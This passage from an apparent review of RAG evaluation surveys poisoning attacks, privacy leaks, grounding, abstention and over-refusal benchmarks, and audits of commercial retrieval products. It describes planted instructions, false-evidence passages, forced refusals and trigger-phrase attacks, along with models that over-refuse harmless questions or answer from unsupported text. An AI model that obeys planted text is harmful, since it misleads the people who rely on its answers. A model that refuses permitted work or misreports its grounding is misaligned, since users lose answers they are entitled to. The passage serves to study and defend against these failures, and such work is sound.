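ChatGLM has the worst result on two of the three attacks but the second-best average, because the fake warning never made it refuse. Liang and colleagues conclude that lighter models can be safer than stronger ones, and suggest that stronger models may be more sensitive to these attacks. Another possible reason is that small models follow instructions poorly in general and might ignore a genuine warning too. The benchmark does not distinguish between these explanations, and all eight models tested are now old.

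The other components had similar trade-offs. The retriever that combined two search methods and reordered the results resisted noise best but was more vulnerable to conflicting passages. A filter that compressed the retrieved text removed advertisements and fake warnings, but it also removed details that the generator needed to answer fully or resolve a conflict.

### From PoisonedRAG to RAG Security Bench

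Much of the research on poisoning builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes passages that the retriever will select for that question and that will lead the generator to give that answer. According to *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), the attack succeeded 90% of the time on standard question sets.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated it in RAG Security Bench, a common test of 13 attacks and 7 defences. *Semantic Chameleon* and *Architecture Matters* (2026) describe this benchmark as the most comprehensive evaluation of poisoning to date. For each type of attack, it has 100 target questions to which the pipeline does not give the attacker's chosen answer without an attack. In the standard set-up, the retriever returns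 five passages, and GPT-4o-mini both writes and judges the answers.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time. Zhang, Xin and colleagues think the language model accounts for most of the difference from the original results. The original experiments used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available, so nobody can test that pipeline again.

They then added to the corpus more passages containing the correct answer, first a medium number and then a large one. The table gives the success rates of five attacks on the three versions.

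| Attack | What the planted text does | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | Supplies false evidence | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Supplies false evidence, with each text optimised separately | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Planted instruction, with access to the retriever's parameters | Orders the model to give a chosen answer | 97% | 14% | 10% |
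| JamInject | Orders the model to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| AgentPoison | Causes a refusal if the question contains a trigger phrase | 99% | 5% | 3% |

Every attack became much weaker when the retriever could find several correct passages, and their ranking by success changed. CorruptRAG-AK was less successful than the planted instruction on the original corpus but more than three times as successful on the medium expansion. A company's corpus may be more like the original, since it often has only one data sheet for each solvent. The engineering company would learn little about its own risk from a result on a corpus that repeats every fact many times.

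An attack with a low success rate can still do damage. On the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG achieved its goal on 11% of the questions. The pipeline answered 65% correctly and gave some other answer or none on the remaining 24%. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) makes such cases visible by reporting separately how often the retriever finds a poisoned document, how often the pipeline abstains and how often it answers correctly.

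All ten generator models that Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared were vulnerable, but Claude resisted false evidence and planted instructions markedly better than the others. Attacks were less effective in multi-turn conversations, because the pipeline rewrote the question before searching and often failed to retrieve passages written for the original wording.

### Defences that suit different attacks

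The next table shows how four of the defences changed the success of three attacks on the original corpus. InstructRAG instructs the model to reason about which passages it can trust. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage or group of passages separately, then combines the answers. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and resolves conflicts between the rest and the model's own knowledge. The perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns low probability.

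| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction, without access to the retriever | JamInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 85% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 7% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 1% |

InstructRAG and RobustRAG have similar averages (35% and 37%), but InstructRAG barely helps against false evidence and RobustRAG leaves more than half of the forced refusals in place. A company therefore can't choose between them on the average alone. It should prefer RobustRAG if it mostly fears altered data sheets and InstructRAG if it mostly fears a blocked service.

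TrustRAG looks best throughout, but it can lower accuracy. The Phantom attack failed on every question even without a defence, and the pipeline answered 99% correctly. With TrustRAG switched on, accuracy fell to 82%. Another defence, which rewrites the question before the search, raised Phantom's apparent success rate from 0% to 30%. The rewriting may have helped the attack, or it may have led to worse search results and ordinary refusals, which the benchmark would also count as successful attacks.

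### What a defence prevents and what it introduces

To tell such cases apart, Dahal and Xiong record four answers to each question, with and without poisoned passages and with and without the defence. Let r be the share of answers that count as a success for the attacker. The first letter of the subscript shows whether the corpus is clean (c) or poisoned (p), and the number whether the defence is off (0) or on (1). Then

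N = r_p0 − r_p1,  H = r_c1 − r_c0,  Γ = N + H.

N is the number of attacker successes that the defence removes, minus those it introduces. H is how much more often the attacker's answer appears with the defence when nobody has attacked. Γ is how much the defence narrows the gap between results on the poisoned and clean corpora.

Dahal and Xiong applied an adapted version of TrustRAG to 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, and an answer counted as a success if it contained the attacker's target words. With one poisoned passage per question, the defence prevented 20 successes and introduced 20 others, so N was 0 and the total stayed at 60. On the clean corpus, the total rose from 17 to 29, so H was 12. Γ was therefore also 12, which looks like an improvement even though the gap narrowed only because the answers from the clean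 corpus got worse.

Those 17 answers contained the attacker's words although nobody had planted anything, so the 60% attack success rate without a defence overstates what the poisoning caused. Of the 60 answers counted as successful attacks, only 46 lacked the target words when the corpus was clean.

Word matching also counts an attack as successful when the model mentions the false claim but rejects it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers themselves, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer to question or reject it. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. By that measure, TrustRAG reduced the attacker's successes from 35 to 11, the best result of the three defences they compared, although it had seemed useless under word matching. On Natural Questions,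 the two scoring methods ranked TrustRAG and the adapted RobustRAG in opposite orders. More attacks succeeded against TrustRAG by word matching (46 against 42), but fewer did according to the judge (7 against 20).

The judge's figures are more convincing but imprecise. In a check of 95 answers, the judge was uncertain about 26 and agreed with the human label on 64 of the other 69. The scoring rule does not always change the result. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) found the same pattern of results with word matching and with a model as judge.

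The experiment also tested the easiest defence to add, an instruction that warns the model about unreliable evidence. The warning increased endorsement of the false answer, as scored by the judge, from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. A company therefore has good reason to test such a warning before relying on it.

### Two kinds of leak in one privacy score

A pipeline can leak private information from its document store or from its generator's training data. Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and the Bad*, found that retrieval exposes the document store to extraction but can reduce leakage of training data. Training-data leakage may fall because the generator relies less on memorised text when its prompt contains retrieved passages.

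A score that averages the two kinds of leak can therefore hide a change in who is at risk. Suppose that, without retrieval, 4% of attempts extract training data and none extract company documents, because the model has no access to them. With retrieval, 1% of attempts extract training data and 3% extract documents. The average is 2% in both cases, but the people at risk have changed from strangers whose details appeared on the web to mostly the company's own staff. The company can fix only the document leaks by removing files from its corpus.

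Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) divide leaks more finely in *SoK*, a systematic review of 72 papers. Private information can escape from the original documents, the embedding database, the retrieved chunks, the answers or the users' prompts. At the answer stage, they distinguish leaks of retrieved text from leaks of training data, and they find that most proposed protections address training data. This leaves a gap in protection against leaks of retrieved text, the new risk that retrieval adds.

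The measures in these papers are just as mixed. Bodea and colleagues define the attack success rate as the percentage of attempts that make the system reveal private content "or otherwise deviate from normal policy". A pipeline could leak more personnel files and still improve on such a measure if it became better at resisting false evidence. Some papers measure how closely an answer's wording matches a private text, and many reuse general question sets that contain nothing private.

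Most proposals in the review for protecting documents remove or mask personal data. Far fewer deal with staff who lack permission to see a file, such as an apprentice who asks about a colleague's sick leave. Bodea and colleagues found very few tests on live systems and no tests of several protections used in sequence. A company can't assume that two measures that each halve the leaks will together remove three quarters of them, since both may catch the same easy cases.

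### Why attack success rates resist averaging

A poisoned document has to pass several steps before it affects an answer. For one question, the probability that the attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(enters the corpus) × P(retrieved, if in the corpus) × P(believed, if retrieved).

If a false manual page has a 5% chance of passing the company's document checks, a 50% chance of then being retrieved and an 80% chance of then convincing the generator, its overall chance of success is 2%. Benchmarks usually assume that the page has passed the checks, which raises the attack success rate for the same pipeline to 40%. Tests that put the text straight into the prompt also assume retrieval, which raises it to 80%.

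Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge also differ. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) sorts attacks by their objective, the attacker's knowledge and the number of documents the attacker can plant for each target question. In RAG Security Bench, a PoisonedRAG attacker knows the exact question but not the corpus, while an AgentPoison attacker knows the corpus and the retriever but not the question. Access to the retriever's parameters made little difference to PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, where it succeeded 64% of the time with access and 62% without.

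The share of altered documents can matter far more. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores and make the pipeline abstain when they find one. With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, two of these detectors stopped 59 of the 60 successful attacks. With five, they stopped none of the 96 successful attacks. One likely reason is that a single planted passage stands out from genuine ones, whereas five resemble each other and fill the whole retrieved set. The attacker's success rate is 1% in one test and 96% in the other, so the average of 48.5% is far from both results.

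The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two pipelines. Suppose an evaluator tries to extract 100 confidential personnel files, each with a separate question.

- Pipeline A has no access check on one folder, which holds 20 of the files. It reveals those 20 at the first request and never reveals the others.
- Pipeline B passes all 100 files to the generator with an instruction to keep them confidential. Each request has an independent 10% chance of revealing the file.

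The expected share of files revealed after n attempts on each is 20% for A and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for B.

| Attempts per file | Pipeline A | Pipeline B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | B |
| 2 | 20% | 19% | B |
| 3 | 20% | 27% | A |
| 10 | 20% | 65% | A |

The company can choose between A and B only if it knows how many times someone could try before anybody noticed. It also needs to know the cause, because A needs one access check and B should never have given the generator the files.

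Averaging the one-attempt and ten-attempt results would favour A, but only because the evaluator chose to include ten attempts. The evaluator could more usefully describe a few attackers the company might face and report a rate for each. These could be an employee who can upload a single page, a supplier whose brochure enters the corpus automatically, and an apprentice who can ask ten questions before the system raises an alarm.

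### Attack rates and harm to ordinary users

Even a realistic attack rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter harm. Suppose 50 of the million questions the assistant receives in a year are about the solvent for the coating line. If someone plants a false manual page that works 80% of the time and stays in the corpus all year, 40 answers will recommend a banned solvent. If the chance of anyone planting such a page in a given year is 5%, the expected number of these answers is 2 a year. In the earlier example, the same assistant gave 92 unsafe answers a year to harmful requests without any attacker.

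The attack still matters despite this comparison. An attacker can choose the question where a false answer would do the most damage, and the 40 bad answers would all concern the same machine. A data leak may need only one successful attempt to do harm, and the person whose personnel file is exposed may never have used the assistant.

Attackers also make expected harm harder to estimate. For ordinary questions, the company can estimate exposure from past use. But a weakness that becomes known attracts attempts, so exposure to an attack can rise with its success rate. Past use is a poor predictor of how many attacks will follow once someone publishes a method that works.

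Defences, though, affect ordinary users all the time. Dahal and Xiong set their detectors to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions, which would cause about 10,000 unnecessary abstentions on a million questions a year. Even if the detector stopped the false manual page every time, it would prevent 40 dangerous answers in a year with an attack and 2 in an average year. Against this threat alone, the detector would be worth using only if the company considered one recommendation of a banned solvent at least as bad as 5,000 unnecessary abstentions.

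## Benchmark tests of grounding, abstention and over-refusal

Most people who use a document assistant don't want to attack or misuse it. The pipeline can still fail them by giving ungrounded answers, answering when it should abstain, or over-refusing. Researchers have built benchmarks for all three failures, but the results can mislead when read as safety scores, because a supported answer can still be unsafe and a refusal can do harm.

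### How evaluators score grounding

To score grounding, an evaluator, usually with the help of a language model, splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved documents. The score is the supported share:

grounding = supported claims / all claims.

Suppose the apprentice asks how to clean the rollers of the coating line. The retriever finds an old manual page about RollClean, a water-based cleaner. The manufacturer has since changed the recipe, and RollClean is now a flammable solvent. The assistant's answer makes five claims.

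| Claim in the answer | Does the page support it? | Is it true today? |
|---|---|---|
| RollClean removes coating residue | Yes | Yes |
| Staff should apply it with a cloth | Yes | Yes |
| It works best while the rollers are hot | Yes | No, the vapour can catch fire |
| Gloves are unnecessary | Yes | No, it damages the skin |
| The line can restart at once | Yes | No, the vapour must clear first |

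The answer scores 5/5, or 100%, for grounding, but an apprentice who follows it could start a fire. Suppose the generator instead ignores the last three points on the page and, from its own knowledge of solvents, advises letting the rollers cool, wearing gloves and airing the room. The answer is now safe, but its grounding falls to 2/5, or 40%, so a score based on grounding alone would rank the dangerous answer higher.

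*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) includes a test that replaces the correct answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one, so that abstaining is the only correct response. The test is demanding because a generator can detect the error only if it has other information about the subject. It will have none about a company's private procedures, so the company needs another way to keep its documents up to date.

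The formula also leaves evaluators to choose whether to score individual claims or whole answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, only 77% of five-claim answers (0.95⁵) are fully supported, so the same pipeline can score 95% or 77%. An answer with one invented claim among five has a claim-level score of 80%, and padding it with five trivial claims copied from the documents raises this to 90% without removing the invented claim. An abstention contains no claims, so evaluators have to leave it out or give it an arbitrary score.

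Users may not notice an unsupported claim if it comes with a citation. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, a commentary on RAG evaluation, describes a 2025 experiment in which people trusted answers more if they included citations, even randomly chosen ones. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less. A wrong drying time may therefore do more harm with a data sheet cited than without one.

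### Passages that distract the generator

Some ungrounded and wrong answers begin with the retriever. Evaluators usually score retrievers with measures designed for people who read a list of search results from the top. One common measure, nDCG, gives more credit for relevant passages that rank higher and treats all irrelevant passages as equally worthless. But a generator receives every retrieved passage, and an irrelevant one can lead to a wrong answer.

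In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by giving a model only that passage and the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. They then gave six open models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were highly distracting (an effect above 0.8) than when they were weakly distracting (below 0.2). The usual retrieval measures give both sets of passages the same score.

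Their replacement, UDCG, assigns each passage a utility u. For a relevant passage, u is the probability that the model answers when it sees only that passage. For an irrelevant one, u is minus that probability. With k passages,

UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻ ),

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the positive and negative utilities, γ is a weight that they set to 1/3, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. One relevant passage with a utility of 0.9 and four weak distractors at −0.1 give 0.54. If the distractors are at −0.9, the result is 0.49.

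To test UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues gave each model ten different sets of passages per question and ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, abstentions next and wrong answers last. They report that UDCG correlates with this ranking up to 36% more strongly than the traditional measures do. The average gain over their six models and five datasets is smaller, at about 18%, with a correlation of 0.64 for UDCG and 0.54 for nDCG. Simply counting the share of relevant passages gives 0.58.

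In another experiment, more relevant to safety, they selected the best five of 25 passages for each question, once by relevance alone and once by utility. With Llama 3.3 70B, selecting by utility raised correct answers only from 78.4% to 80.2% but cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%, because the model abstained more often. An evaluator who looked only at correct answers would have missed most of the benefit. The selection relied on perfect relevance labels, however, so a real retriever would gain less. UDCG also requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial providers do not supply.

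### RARE: changing the question and the documents

A company also needs to know whether a pipeline that works on clean test questions will still work with typing errors and poor documents. For the *RARE* benchmark, published in June 2025, Zeng, Cao and colleagues generated 48,322 questions from company reports, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. They tested nine generators on 6,000 of the questions.

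They altered each question in four ways, by changing characters, replacing words, rewriting the grammar and adding irrelevant information. They also varied the documents in three ways. They deleted the answer from the correct passage, reworded the passage by translating it into another language and back, or used whatever three different retrievers found.

The score is the share of responses that are robust. If the generator can answer a question without documents, a robust response is a correct answer, whatever the documents contain. If it can't, a robust response is a correct answer when the documents contain one, and otherwise a reply that the information is missing. The table gives results for five of the nine generators.

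| Generator | All combinations | Altered questions, correct document | Original question, altered documents | Original question, real retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.542 | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.542 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.422 | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |

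Qwen3-14B has the best overall score, 0.566, which means that more than four in ten of its responses were not robust. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B have identical overall scores, although GPT-4.1 is more robust to altered questions and Llama 3.1 70B to altered documents. Zeng, Cao and colleagues conclude that altered documents are consistently the weakest point, which is true of seven of the nine generators. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, did worst with real retrieval.

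The low document scores may partly reflect a conflict between the test's prompt and its scoring rule. The prompt instructs the generator to answer strictly from the documents and to reply "no such info" if they do not relate to the question, but under the scoring rule it should use its own knowledge if it has any. A generator that follows the prompt when the passage no longer contains the answer can therefore lose points for abstaining, even though the engineering company would want it to abstain. Before using such a score, the company has to decide whether its assistant may answer from memory.

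### Questions that the documents cannot answer

To test abstention properly, an evaluator needs questions that look as if the corpus should answer them. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, presented an early method for producing them from any corpus. Their framework, UAEval4RAG, covers six kinds of request:

- underspecified questions, such as "How long must it dry?" with no coating named
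- questions with a false premise
- nonsense
- requests for a format that the pipeline cannot produce, such as a photo
- harmful requests
- questions on the right subject whose answer is not in the corpus

For the first five kinds of request, a language model reads a random chunk of the corpus and writes a related request. For the last kind, the software collects recent news on the corpus's subjects, writes questions about it and discards any that the existing documents answer. A judge then labels each response acceptable or not by the rules for that kind of request. For example, if a question is underspecified, asking which coating the user means is acceptable.

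Peng and colleagues combine the results into a joint score, 0.7 × correctness on answerable questions + 0.3 × the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable ones. They say that users should choose their own weights. The table shows their results for GPT-4o with three different prompts on a corpus of Wikipedia pages for trivia questions.

| Prompt | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable requests handled acceptably | Joint score |
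|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 77.6% |
| With instructions to reject, version 1 | 88.4% | 84.3% | 87.2% |
| With instructions to reject, version 2 | 74.8% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

Version 1 greatly improved abstention without reducing the number of correct answers. The default prompt and version 2 have almost the same joint score, but the assistant mishandles nearly half of the unanswerable requests with the default prompt and fails a quarter of the answerable ones with version 2. That difference would matter to a company worried about invented drying times.

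On the same test, one model can also abstain too often and another too rarely. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and passages that models had handled correctly, for example by adding a contradiction or deleting a necessary fact. Only minor alterations left the question answerable. With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model at declining for the right reason, doing so in 73.0% of cases with a single document and 36.1% with several. These two percentages understate how often it avoided a bad answer, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure.

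*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026), the most recent of these benchmarks, distinguishes honest abstentions from false denials. It uses the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood in March 2025, and its 300 unanswerable questions concern items documented only later, such as copper horse armour. A model abstains correctly if it replies that its documents do not mention the item, but not if it replies that no such item exists, because the item's absence from the documents does not prove that. In the engineering company, the equivalent error would be to tell an apprentice holding a newly delivered solvent that the product does not exist, and then to give instructions for a different one.

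Thakur and colleagues tested 40 configurations of 27 models, running 13 of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. A single search that returned five passages significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. Letting the model request up to two more rounds of search significantly lowered that rate in 30, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining, so a company can't assume that upgrading its model will improve abstention.

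*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite effect of retrieval. It tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 flawed questions that take several steps to work through. Access to search lowered the rate of correct refusals for nine of the ten models, and the highest rate with search was only 42.9%. The models could search up to eight times, so the result fits the harm that *DeclineCraft* found from repeated searching. However, the number of searches may not fully explain the result. Many of the questions have a false premise that a model might recognise without any documents, and a long chain of otherwise sensible steps may lead it to continue instead of refusing.

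Underspecified questions were the hardest kind in both *HopRefusalBench* and UAEval4RAG. In *HopRefusalBench*, no model handled more than 11.6% of them correctly. They are also easy to ask by accident, since an apprentice standing next to a machine, for example, may well forget to name it.

### Refusals caused by retrieved text

Retrieved documents can also make a generator decline harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built 2,970 test cases to measure this. Each case combines a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful, in one of 15 arrangements. The subjects include chemistry, medicine, law, finance and cybersecurity. In one case, the harmless question is how to evaluate a patient's chest pain, and the passages include a text about a fake medical certificate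 for euthanasia.

On the 495 held-out test cases, Llama 3.1 8B declined 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5 7B declined 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law. This is a concern for an engineering company whose corpus contains many warnings about toxic and explosive substances, although a data sheet is much less alarming than the bomb-making instructions in some of the test passages.

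The 53.4% probably includes some correct abstentions. Maskey and colleagues told the models to use only the passages, and their judge counted it as a refusal when a model replied that the question could not be answered. Replacing useful passages with harmful ones also removes information, so a model following the instruction would abstain more often even if the harmful text itself did not trigger refusals. A comparison with harmless but irrelevant passages would separate the effect of harmful text from that of missing information.

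They also propose a remedy, which shifts the model's internal activations towards those it has when it answers harmless questions. This cut Llama's rate to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero. They chose the settings partly on cases from the test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. The main results also give no refusal rate for harmful requests after the change, so a company can't tell whether the method corrects over-refusal or makes the model refuse less often in general.

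### Why a refusal rate cannot serve as a safety score

Every request is either harmful or harmless, and the pipeline either answers or declines it. The table shows these four outcomes for three hypothetical versions of the pipeline, each tested on 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless questions whose answers are in the corpus.

| Outcome | Working pipeline | Poorly trained generator | Broken retriever |
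|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | 880 | 800 | 360 |
| Harmless, declined (over-refusal or needless abstention) | 20 | 100 | 540 |
| Harmful, answered | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| Harmful, declined | 90 | 10 | 95 |
| Refusal rate over all requests | 11% | 11% | 63.5% |

The working pipeline and the one with the poorly trained generator have the same refusal rate, although the second answers nine times as many harmful requests. The pipeline with the broken retriever has by far the highest refusal rate, because the retriever returns unrelated passages and the generator usually abstains.

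The broken pipeline still scores best when the rate covers only harmful requests, because it declines 95 of 100. An and colleagues' Gemma-7B looked safer than it was for a similar reason. Peng and colleagues point out that a theme-park chatbot will probably reject a question about committing financial crime because its corpus has nothing on the subject, rather than because the request is harmful. In their tests, a GPT-4-based pipeline handled 60% and 63% of harmful requests acceptably on two corpora with about 2.5 chunks per question, but only 38% on a third with 4.0. They suggest that the pipeline often rejected requests on the two smaller-ratio corpora because it lacked information.

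The company should therefore report the share of harmful requests answered and the share of harmless, answerable questions declined, side by side. If both numbers move as the last column shows, it should check the retriever before treating the change as an improvement, because fixing a retriever fault may bring the harmful answers back.

### Whether grounding belongs in a safety score

A nurse might ask a medicine-lookup assistant for a child's dose when the documents give only the adult dose, and the generator might invent a figure. Cases like this are why some people would include grounding in a safety score. Trappolini and colleagues note that in fields such as biomedicine a wrong answer can do more harm than admitting uncertainty, and Muhamed and colleagues say that the ability to decline when the documents are flawed is critical for safety.

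The case against counting grounding errors as safety failures is clearest for an assistant that answers trivia questions, because inventing a film's release year does little harm. Counting such errors can also hide real safety failures. Suppose the trivia assistant's safety score is the average of its grounding score and the share of harmful requests it declines. If an update raises grounding from 90% to 98% and lowers the share declined from 98% to 94%, the safety score rises from 94% to 96%, although the assistant now answers three times as many harmful requests.

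A grounded answer can still be wrong, so opponents would rather have a pharmacist check even the medical assistant's answers for dangerous errors. A pharmacist's check measures the harm more directly, but no pharmacist can check thousands of answers a month. Software can, and it can flag every dose that the documents do not support.

Counting ungrounded answers only on hazardous topics therefore suits both assistants. The medical assistant's safety score should include unsupported clinical claims, provided that pharmacists also check a sample of the supported ones. The trivia assistant's score should leave out grounding.

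## Audits and incidents: retrieval products in use

Benchmark designers choose the documents and questions they test with. Audits and incident reports come closer to the conditions of a product in use, where the documents were collected for other purposes, administrators may have set the access rights years ago, and the questions come from people who need an answer. But evaluators control little of the system, often can't see what the retriever found, and seldom know how many questions users asked in total, which they would need to turn a count of failures into a rate.

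### Three commercial products with the same documents

In the most controlled of the recent tests, *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) uploaded the same 1,000 web documents to RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. In August 2026 they asked each product 1,000 short factual questions three times. The questions came from a public benchmark rather than from users. All three researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, so they had an interest in the result. Their own product did not come first, and they published the answers and the judges' votes for others to check.

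Do Rosario and colleagues collected one document for each question, then discovered that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. They kept those 18 questions as knowledge-gap questions, which they call canaries. Nothing in the corpus supports an answer to these questions, so a product that gives one is relying on what its model learned in training, or guessing. The researchers count any such answer as a failure, even if it is true.

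Their score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong answer or any answer to a knowledge-gap question. A product with probability p of being right gains an average of p − 4(1 − p) points by answering an ordinary question, which is positive only if p is above 80%.

| Product | Correct, all questions | Correct when it answered | Abstained | Knowledge-gap questions answered | Score with penalty |
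|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but their abstention rates differed more than fiftyfold. Gemini gave the most correct answers, but OpenAI scores highest when wrong answers carry a 4-point penalty. With a 9-point penalty, CustomGPT.ai also scores higher than Gemini.

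These reversals depend heavily on the 18 knowledge-gap questions. Without those questions, OpenAI's lead over Gemini would shrink from 0.069 to about 0.015, and even the full lead narrowly misses the study's threshold for statistical significance. If true answers to these questions counted as correct, Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1 point, and CustomGPT.ai would come last at all four penalties tested. Even so, Gemini answered these questions far more often than the others did, in 53 of 54 trials, compared with 12 for OpenAI and 9 for CustomGPT.ai.

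The products also received different prompts. OpenAI's and Google's were told to rely on the documents and given wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such an instruction with each question, which Do Rosario and colleagues realised only afterwards. Their product therefore abstained most often without being told to, while the other two products' abstention rates partly reflect the prompt. Google's product also ran on a Flash model because the researchers' account allowed too few requests to the larger Pro model. The table compares three configurations, and a customer who changed the prompt or the model could get a different ranking.

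Two of the products show whether the retriever found anything, which helps explain the failures. Excluding the knowledge-gap questions, CustomGPT.ai abstained 289 times and cited no sources in 258 of those cases. Most of its abstentions therefore probably come from the search rather than an overcautious generator. Gemini's 70 wrong answers to the same questions all had retrieved text attached, so having sources did not mean an answer was right.

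According to do Rosario and colleagues, a product that never declines to answer would probably invent answers about private documents, because the model has no relevant knowledge of them. This is plausible, but they could not test it because their corpus came from the public web.

### Legal research tools with their own databases

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested products that search their vendors' own legal databases. The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test, so they could not choose questions to suit the results. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and the general model GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand.

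Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% of the questions and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. With about 200 questions, sampling error alone could shift the 42% by roughly 7 percentage points either way. The questions were also designed to find weaknesses, so a lawyer's everyday questions might produce far fewer errors. The products have had more than two years to change since the test.

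The audit counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. A single hallucination rate therefore doesn't distinguish false answers from ungrounded ones. Citing an irrelevant case for a correct rule may only embarrass a lawyer, but relying on a rule that does not exist may lose the lawyer the case.

Outside testers need access to a product before they can audit it. According to *Hallucination-Free?*, legal AI products have far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields.

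### News answers from the live web

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest audit of news answers with the BBC. For its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists judged the answers, bringing expertise that automatic judges may lack.

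AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as a missing source or one that did not match the claim, in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. These two figures add up to 51%, more than the 45% with any significant problem, so a score that summed them would count at least 6% of the answers twice.

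The overall rate of significant problems, 45%, describes none of the four assistants well. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the average for the other three was about 35%.

The audit could detect ungrounded and outdated claims. A companion guide to the failures by the EBU and BBC also lists invented links and refusals to answer legitimate news questions. The EBU and BBC report some improvement since an earlier BBC study but caution that the results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with that study's.

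A later audit gives a more favourable impression because it tested something different. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge such claims. This is close to a test of poisoned documents, except that the false pages were already on the web. Unlike the broadcasters' headline figures, the results also compare chatbots with what people might use instead.

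Surveys can roughly measure exposure. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news each week. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that 21% of UK adults had used AI for news in the past month. Both surveys count people, not questions, so multiplying the broadcasters' 45% by the number of users would not give the number of flawed answers.

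Severity depends partly on whether readers check the original source. In the Reuters Institute survey, only 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to it from a chatbot. Many of them seldom or never use chatbots for news, so the share among regular users may be much higher.

### A workplace assistant that ignored a label

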